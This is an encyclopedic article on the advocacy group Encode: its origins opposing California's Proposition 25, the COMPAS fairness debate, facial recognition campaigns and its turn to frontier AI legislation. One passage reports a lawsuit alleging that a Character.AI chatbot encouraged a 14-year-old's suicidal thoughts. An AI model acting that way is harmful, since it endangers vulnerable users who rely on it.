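# Encode: from algorithmic-justice campaigning to frontier AI risk advocacy

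## What is Encode, and what has it campaigned on?

Encode is an American advocacy group that works on laws for artificial intelligence (AI). Sneha Revanur, a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, California, founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020. By its own account, it began as a "single-issue campaign" against Proposition 25, a state ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with software for scoring the risk of releasing an arrested person before trial. The students continued campaigning after Californians voted the measure down that November.

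In its first year, the group consisted largely of school friends working in their spare time. Metz's September 2021 CNN profile, *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*, described Revanur and 15 other teenagers holding town halls, writing opinion pieces, and phoning and texting voters. By then Revanur counted about 250 volunteers, and nobody drew a salary. The only grant she gave a figure for was $5,000 from the We Are Family Foundation, a charity that supports young activists. That year, the foundation's *Sneha Revanur* described the project's aim as "racial, social and economic justice in the age of artificial intelligence".

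Encode is now a professional lobbying and policy organisation. It dropped "Justice" from its name in late 2024. In August 2026, its home page listed ten staff, seven of them in Washington and one in Sacramento, California's capital. Revanur is president, and under her are two co-executive directors, a general counsel and several policy advisers. Much of their work is on the text of bills. In California, an outside organisation can co-sponsor a bill by formally backing it and working on it with the legislator who carries it. In a May 2026 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Revanur said co-sponsorship had put her colleagues "in the room" for many of the negotiations over two bills on the most powerful AI models.

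The aims have changed along with the staff. Encode's *Our values and priorities* lists three: preventing catastrophes that AI makes possible, keeping children and families safe online, and preventing an extreme concentration of power. The group's home page lists eight "recent wins", none of which concerns bail, policing or facial recognition. Three are state laws on the most capable models, in California, New York and Illinois. Another is the defeat of a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, an example of federal preemption, in which a national law or rule blocks or overrides state ones. The other four are a federal law against sexual deepfakes, changes to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, a provision that keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands, and an instruction to the Pentagon's research agency to put more work into the reliability of AI.

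### Algorithmic justice and frontier AI

Algorithmic justice means campaigning against unfair or oppressive uses of automated systems, such as biased risk scores and facial recognition. Revanur used the phrase in a Thomson Reuters Foundation profile, published by BusinessLIVE as *US youth activists fight for ‘algorithmic justice’* (2021), where she complained that her generation had risen up over climate and guns but not over this. The systems need not be sophisticated. Metz cautioned that, as far as anyone knew, the risk-scoring software in American courts did not use AI. The campaigners object to institutions letting a score or a match decide something about a person. They focus on present harms, meaning the damage that AI systems already in use do to people, including discrimination, surveillance and deepfake abuse.

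Facial recognition software, for example, compares a face in a photograph or video with stored pictures and returns a likely match. Metz reported that it is less accurate on people of colour and that its use had led to the wrongful arrest of several Black men. Damilola Awofisayo, who became Encode Justice's director of external affairs, had experienced a milder version of this error at a summer camp, where the software matched another person's picture to a video of her and she received an identity card with the wrong face on it. In cases like these, one can usually identify the person harmed and the institution that relied on the software. The natural remedy is to restrict that institution's use of it, as Minneapolis did by forbidding its police to use facial recognition.

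A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. There is no fixed threshold, and each law sets its own. People who campaign on frontier models worry most about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties or comparable damage, including through weapons or loss of human control. Some of what they fear has not happened, so they tend to cite precursors. In a January 2024 interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reprinted in Encode Justice's *In the News*, Revanur said that researchers had used an AI system meant for drug discovery to design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons in only hours. That system was a specialised tool, not a frontier model in the usual sense, and someone would still have had to make the molecules it listed. The worry is that a general-purpose model could do the same for anyone who asks, and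 help them make the weapons too.

By 2026 the frontier agenda also concerned incidents that had already happened, not only harms that may still lie ahead. That November, legal scholars met at Harvard to discuss what a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, meant for government, as reported in Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026). The remedies still differ from those of algorithmic justice because they fall on the developer and are meant to work before the damage is done. The New York law, for instance, requires frontier companies to be open about their safety measures and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

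Some of Encode's causes don't fit well under either algorithmic justice or frontier AI risk. In October 2024 Encode issued a statement on the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida whose mother alleges in a lawsuit that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. If the allegation is right, this was a present harm, but it didn't involve biased scoring or policing. The same is true of sexual deepfakes. Encode backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing them a federal crime and which, according to Encode, the House of Representatives passed by 409 votes to 2. In February 2026 Encode and the children's advocacy organisation Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision to drop a Californian ballot initiative on AI and children. "We cannot have industry writing its own rules", they wrote in a joint statement (Fairplay, 2026). Children's safety has been the most lasting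 of Encode's concerns about present harms, though its founders did not set out to work on it in 2020.

People who worry about biased software and people who worry about catastrophe are rivals partly because they compete for legislators' limited hearing time and foundations' limited money. A politician who has carried one AI bill may also feel that the subject is dealt with. But the two groups also disagree about the technology itself, and Revanur has held both positions. She told 80,000 Hours that in 2020 she would have said the main danger was that AI "wouldn't be good enough", and that people would defer to it anyway. Now she is frightened that society underestimates how capable it is becoming. People who think the software does not work can hear talk of machines beyond human control as free advertising for the companies that sell it, while those who expect such machines within a few years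 can see a fight over bail scores as a poor use of the time left.

In about 2024, Encode Justice's home page blamed "AI factionalism" for "a false choice between focusing on current harms and preparing for emerging threats". The group had an interest in taking this view, because it had made its name on present harms, was taking up catastrophic risk, and needed allies on both sides. The view seems right in principle, since people can care about both wrongful arrests and bioweapons. It is less convincing in practice, because a small organisation has limited time to divide between the two.

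The two sides do now sign things together. On 16 September 2026 Encode signed a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group allied with Encode. The other signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which exists to lobby on AI risk, and Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which were campaigning on other subjects decades before the AI debate. They wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and for the states to keep the right to go further than Congress. They mentioned child safety rules for chatbots only near the end, as something else that deserves attention, and did not mention discrimination or police surveillance, so in this instance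 at least, the two sides cooperated on the frontier camp's terms.

### Chronology, 2020 to 2026

- **July 2020:** Revanur founds Encode Justice.
- **November 2020:** California voters reject Proposition 25.
- **September 2021:** Encode Justice joins a week of action in Massachusetts against facial recognition.
- **May 2023:** Revanur leads a letter from ten youth organisations on AI oversight.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a Californian frontier AI bill.
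- **Late 2024:** Encode Justice becomes Encode.
- **April 2025:** The House of Representatives passes the TAKE IT DOWN Act.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, California's frontier AI law.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- **July 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315.
- **September 2026:** Encode signs the letter to Senate leaders on binding safety standards.

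### The sources and their limits

Most of the available information about Encode comes from its own websites and press releases or from interviews with its founder, Revanur. The rest comes from press profiles, the official records of bills and a few critics. The profiles are mostly admiring, and their writers took the numbers from Revanur. She put the original group at 10 friends and classmates in the Thomson Reuters Foundation profile of June 2021. Three months later Metz reported 15 volunteers besides Revanur, and by January 2024 the figure in the *Bulletin* was "20 or 30 kids". In the same *Bulletin* interview, Revanur spoke as though a network of about 900 students in 30 countries had existed just after the 2020 vote, although she had given CNN a figure of about 250 ten months after that vote. These discrepancies are minor, but they suggest how dates can get lost when one person tells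 a story many times.

Some profiles contain errors. Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech* opens by saying that California voters passed a law against cash bail in 2018. The state legislature passed that law, and voters rejected it in 2020. Few accounts are hostile. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, published by a conservative research centre that tracks the money behind advocacy groups, labels funders and partners "left-leaning" or "left-wing". It agrees with what Revanur had told Politico about the main early funder, the Omidyar Network.

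Encode's claims of credit can't be settled from bill records, which show who sponsored a law but not whose lobbying changed a vote. On its home page, Encode writes of the alliance against federal preemption, "We built and still run the historic coalition". Revanur was more modest with 80,000 Hours, saying that her group had been able to contribute alongside allies such as Americans for Responsible Innovation.

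Revanur's motive for founding Encode in 2020, when she was 15, is harder to establish. The fullest interview with her is also one of the latest. Qureshi (2026) recorded it for 80,000 Hours on 26 and 28 May 2026, almost six years after the founding, for an audience that largely shares her present worries. Qureshi did press her, including on whether Encode's efforts had really made the difference in California, but her account of what she was thinking in 2020 rested only on her memory.

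Encode's own biography of Revanur has changed its account of why she started the group. A copy from March 2026 stated only that she had launched it in July 2020 while in high school. A few months later, the biography added that she had acted "upon realizing that strategic advocacy would be crucial to making AI go well", using a stock phrase among people who work on catastrophic risk. By August, *Sneha Revanur* stated instead that advocacy was going to be crucial "as AI got more important". Revanur had been more specific in 2021, when she told Metz that a news investigation into racial bias in a crime-prediction tool had been "a very rude awakening". The group's older account of its origins has a similar problem. It lists "potential catastrophic risk" among the challenges for which the students kept their movement alive after the 2020 vote, yet in 2023 Revanur told Politico that they had been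 "somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI".

The newer version has some basis. She was already comparing her cause with the climate movement in 2021, so she may well have expected AI to become a large political issue, and in the 2026 interview she openly admits that she had been dismissive of more powerful systems. Still, her words from 2021 are better evidence of why she acted in 2020 than a staff biography from 2026.

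## How did a campaign against Proposition 25 give rise to the group?

The news investigation that shook Revanur was a 2016 study by ProPublica, a nonprofit American newsroom. It examined COMPAS, a program that scored arrested people in a Florida county for their risk of reoffending. In the *Bulletin* interview that Encode Justice reprinted, she said she came across Proposition 25 a couple of years after the study and saw that it would write "very similar algorithms" into Californian law. She was right that the measure relied on risk scores. But hardly any Californian county used COMPAS, and the measure would also have abolished cash bail, which she thought unjust too.

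### What Senate Bill 10 would have changed

Bail is money that an arrested person puts up to guarantee that they will return to court. In California, each county's trial court publishes a list of bail amounts by offence. In 2020 the Los Angeles list set bail at $20,000 for forgery and $250,000 for setting fire to a home, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2020), the state's neutral guide for voters. Someone without that much money can pay a bail agent a fee, typically no more than 10% of the bail, and the agent promises to pay the court the full amount if the person doesn't appear. The agent keeps the fee whatever happens. The industry collected about $560 million in fees in 2018. People who can't raise even the fee generally stay in jail.

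Bail amounts vary widely within California. *Reforming Pretrial Justice in California* (Harris and Lofstrom, 2020), a study for the nonpartisan Public Policy Institute of California, gave the bail for first-degree robbery as $25,000 in Fresno and $200,000 in San Bernardino County. It also cited figures from 12 counties for 2011 to 2015, in which 49% of white people booked into jail were eventually released before trial, compared with 34% of African Americans. Much of that gap is associated with differences in the charges and in where the arrests happened. *California Bail Reform* (Presley Center of Crime and Justice Studies, 2020) put the remaining difference at less than 2% after accounting for such factors.

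Senate Bill 10, by the Democratic state senator Robert Hertzberg, would have ended money bail from October 2019. Governor Jerry Brown signed it in August 2018. The bail industry then forced a referendum, as the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020) reported, and the law went on hold. A yes vote on Proposition 25 would have put the law into effect, so the bail companies campaigned for a no vote.

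The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018) would have released most people arrested for a misdemeanour within 12 hours of booking, without using an algorithm. The exceptions included people arrested for domestic violence or stalking and those with a record of repeatedly missing court. These people, and everyone booked for a felony, would have gone through a pretrial risk assessment, in which a scoring tool estimates whether someone will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Court staff or a local public agency, in most places the probation department, would have run the tool, looked up the person's record and sorted them into one of three risk levels.

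- **Low risk:** release within 24 hours, or 36 if there was good reason for delay, without a judge.
- **Medium risk:** release or jail according to a rule that each county's court would write for itself.
- **High risk:** jail until arraignment, the first court hearing.

Some people, such as those arrested for a violent felony, would have stayed in jail until arraignment whatever their risk score. At arraignment, the judge would have had to release the defendant without payment, on the least restrictive conditions that would suffice, unless the prosecutor asked for preventive detention. That meant jail until trial, with no option to pay for release. To order it, a judge would have needed clear and convincing evidence that no conditions could protect the public or bring the person back to court. The risk score was one of several things the judge could consider at the detention hearing, but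 judges would have had to give it "significant weight" when deciding whether to hold someone until that hearing.

Supporters told voters in the official guide, the California Secretary of State's *Prop 25*, that "Computer algorithms don't make the decisions, judges do." This was true of detention until trial, but not of the first day or two after arrest, when a high score alone would have kept someone in jail because the law barred judges from releasing a high-risk person before arraignment. Courthouse News reported that arraignment should come within 48 hours but could take longer over a weekend or a court holiday.

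Each county's court would have chosen a tool from a list kept by the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts. A state panel of four scoring experts and three judicial officers would have decided which scores counted as low, medium and high. These cutoffs mattered as much as the choice of tool, because lowering the cutoff for "high" by a point could keep many more people in jail.

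The tools are mostly simple points systems. One of them, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. According to *Triage Score* (2026), these nine inputs produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violence. A separate local framework then turns the scores into a recommendation for the judge.

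Harris and Lofstrom estimated that each year about 142,500 people arrested for misdemeanours, who were then held for about two days or longer, would have been released within 12 hours. About 3,000 people arrested for felonies would have waited longer than before, for up to 36 hours. The tool would have scored at least 311,000 people a year, or 38% of those arrested, so Revanur's recollection that it would have applied in "pretty much" all pretrial cases is too strong. Among people booked into jail, 49% of African Americans would have had to wait for an assessment, compared with 37% of white people and Latinos. Harris and Lofstrom had no data to forecast decisions at arraignment or later, which the law's critics feared most.

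### What ProPublica found

COMPAS assigns each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire that most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer when they enter jail. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 from the pretrial stage, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They matched these to criminal records by name and date of birth and looked for a new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They counted anyone who scored 5 or more as higher risk. To compare errors, they used 7,214 people with a full two years of records, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

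COMPAS's predictions were correct for only about 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants, and its mistakes favoured white defendants. Among Broward County defendants who had no new arrest within the two years, it marked about 44.8% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). If a court had jailed everyone in this group marked as higher risk, it would have jailed about 213 more people per 1,000 Black defendants than per 1,000 white defendants. Among those who did have a new arrest, COMPAS marked about 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, but only 28% of Black defendants.

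Revanur correctly reported in the *Bulletin* that the program was about twice as likely to make a false prediction of reoffending for a Black defendant as for a white one. Mic left out the word "false" and wrote that Black people received the higher-risk label at nearly twice the white rate. The actual ratio for the label was about 1.7, and part of that difference reflected a higher rate of new arrests among Black defendants.

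ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but the result still holds. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had kept over 40% more reoffenders than they should have, because they applied the two-year cut-off only to people with no new arrest. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate in the data from 45.1% to 36.2%. It hardly changes the error rates above, because each is calculated only among people with a new arrest or only among people without one, so the relative size of the two groups doesn't matter.

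Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, objected to ProPublica's measure of fairness. In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under the name of its parent brand, equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone who receives it. COMPAS did reasonably well by that standard even in ProPublica's figures, where 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants marked as higher risk had a new arrest.

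### Why both kinds of fairness rarely hold together

Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap ProPublica found follows from the equality Northpointe defended, whenever one group has more new arrests than the other. Four quantities are tied together:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group with a new arrest. PPV, Northpointe's measure, is the share of people marked as higher risk who have a new arrest. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool marks as higher risk. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom it marks as low risk. Under the equation, two groups with the same PPV but different base rates cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

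In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that, in each of two groups with these base rates, a tool identified 60% of the people who were later arrested again and was right about 60% of the people it flagged.

| | Group with 51% base rate | Group with 39% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a new arrest | 510 | 390 |
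| Marked as higher risk | 510 | 390 |
| Marked correctly | 306 | 234 |
| Marked wrongly | 204 | 156 |
| With no new arrest | 490 | 610 |
| Share of these marked wrongly | 42% | 26% |

The 16-point gap appears even though the imaginary tool is equally good at spotting future arrests in both groups. The tool marks more people in the first group, so it makes more mistakes there. That group also has fewer people with no new arrest, so a larger share of them are wrongly marked.

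Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. A score of 30%, for example, should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The proof applies equally to a human judge who estimates risk, so removing the software from courts would not solve the problem.

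COMPAS could still have been harmful. A judge wants to know how often people with a given score reoffend, but a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being jailed anyway. Chouldechova pointed out that unequal errors do damage when a high score brings harsher treatment, as in bail decisions, whereas some agencies use scores to decide who gets help. The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests, not crimes. In *Determining Pretrial Detention by Algorithm*, Blount (2021) cited New York's "stop and frisk" years, when police stopped Black and Latino men in huge numbers and the arrest data rose accordingly. If part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from where police look, a tool can pass Northpointe's test and still reproduce police bias.

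### Did the findings apply to California?

They applied only in part, because few of California's 58 counties used COMPAS. Harris and Lofstrom counted 18 counties using the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, 17 the Ohio Risk Assessment System, four the Public Safety Assessment, two COMPAS and four their own tools. A summary of Harris, Goss and Gumbs (2019), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment in California*, instead gives four counties for COMPAS and two for the Public Safety Assessment. Senate Bill 10 would have let courts choose COMPAS only if the Judicial Council had approved it.

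ProPublica also tested only the program's score for reoffending within two years, not its separate score for failing to appear in court. California's law covered the period before a case ends, and it counted missed court dates as well as new crimes. A tool could make one of these predictions badly and another adequately.

Some of the worry does apply to the tools California used, since they also draw on criminal records and the mathematics of unequal base rates holds for any of them. Evidence about their performance is mixed. A table by the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA, 2024) lists racial bias or disparities for the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco in 2021, but none for the same tool in Kentucky in 2020 or for the Virginia tool in its home state in 2016. The review *Man and machine* (2026) concluded that such tools have predictive power, but that the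 evidence is too weak to say which is most reliable or how one would perform outside the place where researchers tested it. This was a particular concern in California, where the Public Policy Institute of California warned that developers had built many of the tools without Latinos or Asian Americans in their data. The Judicial Council of California tested four tools on Californian cases, but its data ran to the end of December 2020, so the results were not available before the vote.

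The students had good grounds for suspicion but little direct evidence about the software their state would have used. They also needed to show that it was worse than the existing system, in which judges used a schedule of bail amounts. A California Policy Lab study, which Local News Matters reported two weeks before the vote, favoured the other side. It found that an algorithm would have led to more releases and less time in jail for people arrested in San Francisco and Sonoma counties in 2017 and 2018. But the study forecast what the tools would recommend, and judges don't always follow those recommendations. Blount cites research from Kentucky in which judges overrode the presumption against cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

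### An odd alliance for "no"

Supporters of Proposition 25 argued mainly against cash bail. They told the story of Kenneth Humphrey, a senior citizen accused of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne, who spent nearly a year in jail because he could not pay bail. They argued that bail lets rich people go free even when they are dangerous, and that poor people plead guilty so they can go home. The signers of their voter guide arguments included a district attorney, a retired chief public defender and the vice-chair of the California Legislative Black Caucus. In response to concerns about bias, supporters pointed to SB 36, a separate law the legislature had passed in 2019, which requires agencies to test their risk assessment tools regularly and publish the results. The law also requires agencies to disclose how much weight each item carries in a score, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize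 Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025).

On the other side, the bail companies were defending their business. Sheriffs and a victims' group warned that crime would rise, citing the emergency order that had set bail at zero for many offences during the first months of the pandemic. Harris and Lofstrom judged that the state had too little data to know the order's effects. Opponents also objected to the cost of the new system. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that it would cost in the mid hundreds of millions of dollars a year and save county jails possibly in the high tens of millions.

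Civil rights groups that wanted to end cash bail also opposed the measure. Human Rights Watch called for a no vote while also opposing the bail industry's efforts to keep cash bail. It argued that the risk assessment tools reproduce the bias of past policing while appearing scientifically objective, and that whoever controls the cut-offs can use them to jail as many people as they like. It also objected that Senate Bill 10 would let judges order detention outright, whereas under cash bail a judge who wants someone in jail has to set a high bail, which the person might be able to pay.

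Silicon Valley De-Bug, a community group in San Jose, where Revanur lived, had backed an early version of the bill but turned against it after the legislature rewrote it. Its *Those Who Fight for Pretrial Justice Say No to Prop 25* (2020) describes two roommates who argue over beer until one throws a bottle at the other. If police call it felony assault with a deadly weapon, he stays in jail even with a low risk score. If they call it a misdemeanour, he goes home. This is a strong objection to the law, but it concerns police discretion rather than the algorithm, whose low score would have favoured his release.

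Even people who had promoted risk tools were uneasy. The foundation that paid for the Public Safety Assessment welcomed the bill in *Statement by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation* (Arnold Ventures, 2018) but feared that its broad detention powers "could swallow the bill's good intentions". A group of 27 academics withdrew their support for risk tools after the law passed. The Pretrial Justice Institute, for years the tools' leading advocate, wrote "We made a mistake" when it withdrew its own support in February 2020.

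Blount called the result an "unlikely marriage" between the bail industry and civil rights groups, though not all of those groups joined it. The American Civil Liberties Union's Northern California branch had opposed Senate Bill 10, but its director refused to join the bail companies in overturning it, according to Ballotpedia's *California Elimination of Cash Bail Referendum (2020)*. The Southern California branch ended up on the "no" side, as LAist's *Prop 25 Fails* reported. The official campaign against the measure, partly funded by bail insurers, gave voters much the same message about algorithms as the students did. It warned on its website that algorithms might be fine for recommending songs and films but were biased when it came to justice. Alice Huffman, state president of the civil rights group NAACP, made almost the same point in the voter guide.

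The two groups of reformers disagreed mostly about what would follow a defeat. Human Rights Watch expected a no vote to make a better law possible, with strict limits on who could be jailed before trial. Sam Lewis, director of the Anti-Recidivism Coalition and a former prisoner, wanted to pass the imperfect law and improve it over the following years.

### The vote and the students' part in it

About 56% of voters rejected Proposition 25 on 3 November 2020, according to *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. The vote kept cash bail and stopped the state from making risk assessment tools compulsory, but counties could still use them alongside bail. Soon afterwards the digital-rights group EFF pointed out, citing a 2019 count, that 49 of the 58 counties still used them.

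The state also continued to fund them. The legislature had already set aside $75 million for a pilot programme in 17 courts, which ran from 2019 to 2022, and in 2021 it added permanent funding for pretrial programmes in all the state's courts. The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024), a report under the 2019 law on testing, shows that the pilot courts used the Ohio and Virginia tools and the Public Safety Assessment, but not COMPAS. For opponents of risk scores, the no vote was at best a partial victory. It also blocked a part of the law that used no score and would have released those 142,500 people a year within 12 hours.

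Revanur founded Encode Justice in July 2020, four months before the vote and a year and a half after the referendum qualified for the ballot. She had grown up in Silicon Valley with two software engineers as parents and an older sister in the industry, and she told the *Bulletin* that the group would not exist without that upbringing. She chose a name that suggested building justice into technology from the start over one that sounded hostile to technology. The 15 to 30 students who joined her phoned voters, wrote opinion pieces, held events, made informational material and worked with community organisations around the state.

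She said in the *Bulletin* that together they were "eventually able to defeat the measure" by about 13 points. The magazine's introduction presented the vote as proof of "how much just one person can accomplish". A 2023 *Politico* profile, which Encode Justice also reprinted, said more modestly that she "volunteered for the successful campaign" and that her group emerged from it.

*Politico*'s version fits the evidence better. The bail industry had forced the referendum and was spending heavily on it, sheriffs and the NAACP were arguing against the measure in the official voter guide, and activists in Revanur's own city had been fighting the bill since it was in the legislature. Neither Mic nor the *Bulletin* interview says how many voters the students reached, and a few dozen teenagers are very unlikely to have decided a statewide vote with a margin of around 12 or 13 points. Revanur also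 recalled that there was "very little public awareness" of the dangers of algorithms in the process, which is hard to reconcile with a voter guide in which opponents attacked "computer-based profiling" in capital letters. Her other observation, that young people had even less part in the debate, is more plausible and better explains what the students added.

The two accounts of the founding are compatible if Encode Justice began as a small volunteer effort within a much larger campaign. Revanur said that until the vote it was "just a campaign focused on a single ballot measure", and that it became a more formal organisation afterwards. She told Mic that the win made her realise the issue extended beyond California and beyond criminal justice, to health care, voting rights and employment. The students then applied their argument against risk scores to other systems, including facial recognition.

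## What did Encode Justice campaign for from 2020 to 2022?

By May 2021, six months after the vote on Proposition 25, Encode Justice's website listed criminal justice, policing and surveillance, health care, education and immigration as its areas of work, according to InfluenceWatch.

The home page tied these subjects together with the sentence "Algorithms are being used as tools of oppression." Awofisayo told Mic that the key word was "tools", because people can use algorithms for good or evil. In a 2021 podcast interview, The Good Robot's *How Youth Activism is Shaking Up AI with Sneha Revanur*, Revanur gave two examples of good uses, software that removes references to race from criminal cases and software that rates judges on their risk of violating defendants' rights. She opposed "technochauvinism", the belief that technology can solve every problem.

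The slogan fits bail scores and police cameras, which institutions use to control people, but it fits health care less well. Mic's example was a popular program that, according to a 2019 study, put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients for extra care. That is a serious injustice, but "oppression" suggests intent to harm, and a hospital could have used the program in good faith. Nearly all the campaigns that outsiders reported in these years concerned surveillance, especially facial recognition. Health care appeared mostly in the group's lesson plans.

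Asked in 2021 what future dangers other organisations had missed, Revanur said she expected existing harms to move "further down the pipeline" rather than any "radically new harms" to appear. For example, she said, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition might lead to wrongful convictions.

### The two-part case against facial recognition

The students' first objection was that the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota cited error rates of up to 34.7% for dark-skinned women and below 1% for light-skinned men. Those figures match a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Police use a different kind, which matches a face to a name, so the figures don't measure how often police searches go wrong.

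The arrests are more direct evidence. In *True police reform requires regulating surveillance tech, San Jose* (2021), Dodge named three Black men whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match: Robert Williams and Michael Oliver in Detroit, and Nijeer Parks in New jersey, who spent ten days in jail. Some of the students had also been misidentified. Awofisayo missed the first week of her summer camp's programme because of a false match. Another member, Kashyap, recalled in Boston University's *Kashyap* that he joined after software at his high school misidentified him.

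Kashyap recommended that the technology industry hire a more diverse workforce and use more representative data to make its algorithms more accurate and fair. Better software would solve the problem if error were the only one, but a campaign that relied only on error rates would weaken each time a company improved its product.

The second objection was that even accurate facial recognition would threaten liberty. Alexandra Raphling of Encode Justice told Mic that constant surveillance would violate people's rights "even if we could achieve perfect algorithmic neutrality". She feared that people in power would use it to stop others from voting or exercising their civil liberties. Greater accuracy makes this danger worse. Cameras that reliably identify everyone at a protest, for example, give the authorities a list of who was there, and people who expect to be on the list may stay at home.

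A risk score that predicted perfectly would satisfy every definition of fairness in the dispute over COMPAS, but a perfect face-matching system would be the one Raphling feared most. Revanur said these algorithms are "dangerous when they're accurate, and they're dangerous when they're not", so Encode Justice asked for a federal ban on government use of facial recognition rather than fixes to the technology.

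Under this argument, fixing the software isn't enough, but justifying a ban requires a further assumption. A legislature could allow accurate software and restrict its use, for instance by requiring the police to get a warrant before each search. To reject that option too, one has to believe that officials won't keep to the limits or that the technology will spread once they own it. Evan Greer of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future took this view in the group's *30+ organizations plan grassroots push to ban law enforcement use of facial recognition* (2019), saying that "no amount of regulation" could fix the dangers. A ban would also give up whatever the software contributes to solving crimes or keeping intruders out of schools.

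The ACLU of Minnesota added that police direct surveillance tools disproportionately at communities of colour, however accurate the tools are. Better software would not fix that either, because the bias lies in the choice of whom to watch.

### Minneapolis, San Jose and Baltimore

Minneapolis's ban on city use of facial recognition was the clearest victory that Encode Justice could claim a part in. A city council committee heard public comment on the proposal on 10 February 2021, and the full council voted for it two days later, as the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis passes restrictive ban on facial recognition use by police, others* (2021) reported. The ordinance stopped the police and other city departments from acquiring or using the technology, using information derived from it, or hiring a contractor to run it for them. It did not cover the county sheriff's office, which often shared resources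 with the city's police, according to Minnesota Daily's *Minneapolis City Council unanimously votes yes on facial recognition technology ban*.

Encode Justice took part in the campaign to ban facial recognition in Minneapolis, but there is no sign that its testimony changed the result. Metz reported that the group spoke at a public hearing that "resulted in" the ban, and the We Are Family Foundation, which funded the group, credited Revanur with having "directly contributed" to its passage. But the council had scheduled its vote before the hearing. Council member Steve Fletcher led the effort with the ACLU of Minnesota's support, and 18 organisations signed a letter in favour. In *Act Now to Ban Facial Recognition in Minneapolis* (2021), the ACLU branch thanked its coalition partners and the hundreds of residents who had signed a petition, called council members or testified.

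The foundation also wrote that Revanur had "helped introduce a surveillance ordinance in San Jose", though what reached the council in March 2021 was a request to make such an ordinance one of its priorities. Under the proposal, a panel of residents with relevant expertise would have reviewed every surveillance technology a city agency wanted to use, and the council would then have approved or rejected it. It followed a model from nearby Oakland. The campaigners also wanted a citywide ban on facial recognition.

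The request failed to make the council's top two priorities, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose activists, councilmember push surveillance regulation*, although council member Sergio Jimenez backed it. It had also fallen short the year before. Dodge, who founded a local privacy coalition and co-wrote the proposal, counted more than 30 supporting organisations, including the ACLU of Northern California and Silicon Valley De-Bug. Encode Justice may well have been one of them, but neither account mentions it. "Helped introduce" is a generous description of a part in a proposal that others wrote and the council did not prioritise.

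Encode Justice also worked on surveillance rules in Baltimore and a privacy bill in Washington State, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation profile of June 2021, which The Christian Science Monitor also ran as *'An uprising': Youth activists bring digital rights to forefront*. Baltimore's council imposed a moratorium on facial recognition that month, but it didn't fully apply to the city's police and was due to expire in December 2022, according to WYPR's *Baltimore City Council pushes forward facial recognition tech regulation for police* (2022). By May 2023 the moratorium had ended, and council members were proposing to allow purchases of the technology after a public hearing and with the council's permission, according to Biometric Update's *US city ends facial recognition moratorium, considers new rules for police*.

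### Massachusetts schools and a federal ban

The best-documented campaign is a student week of action in Massachusetts from 13 to 17 September 2021, which Encode Justice organised with the state's ACLU branch and the Student Immigrant Movement, a youth-led group. Schools had begun using facial recognition to control who entered, check for masks during the pandemic and supervise remote exams. The ACLU of Massachusetts cited news reports that Clearview AI, which had a database of billions of photographs copied from social media, had tested or installed its software in more than 50 educational institutions across 24 states, including a high school in Massachusetts.

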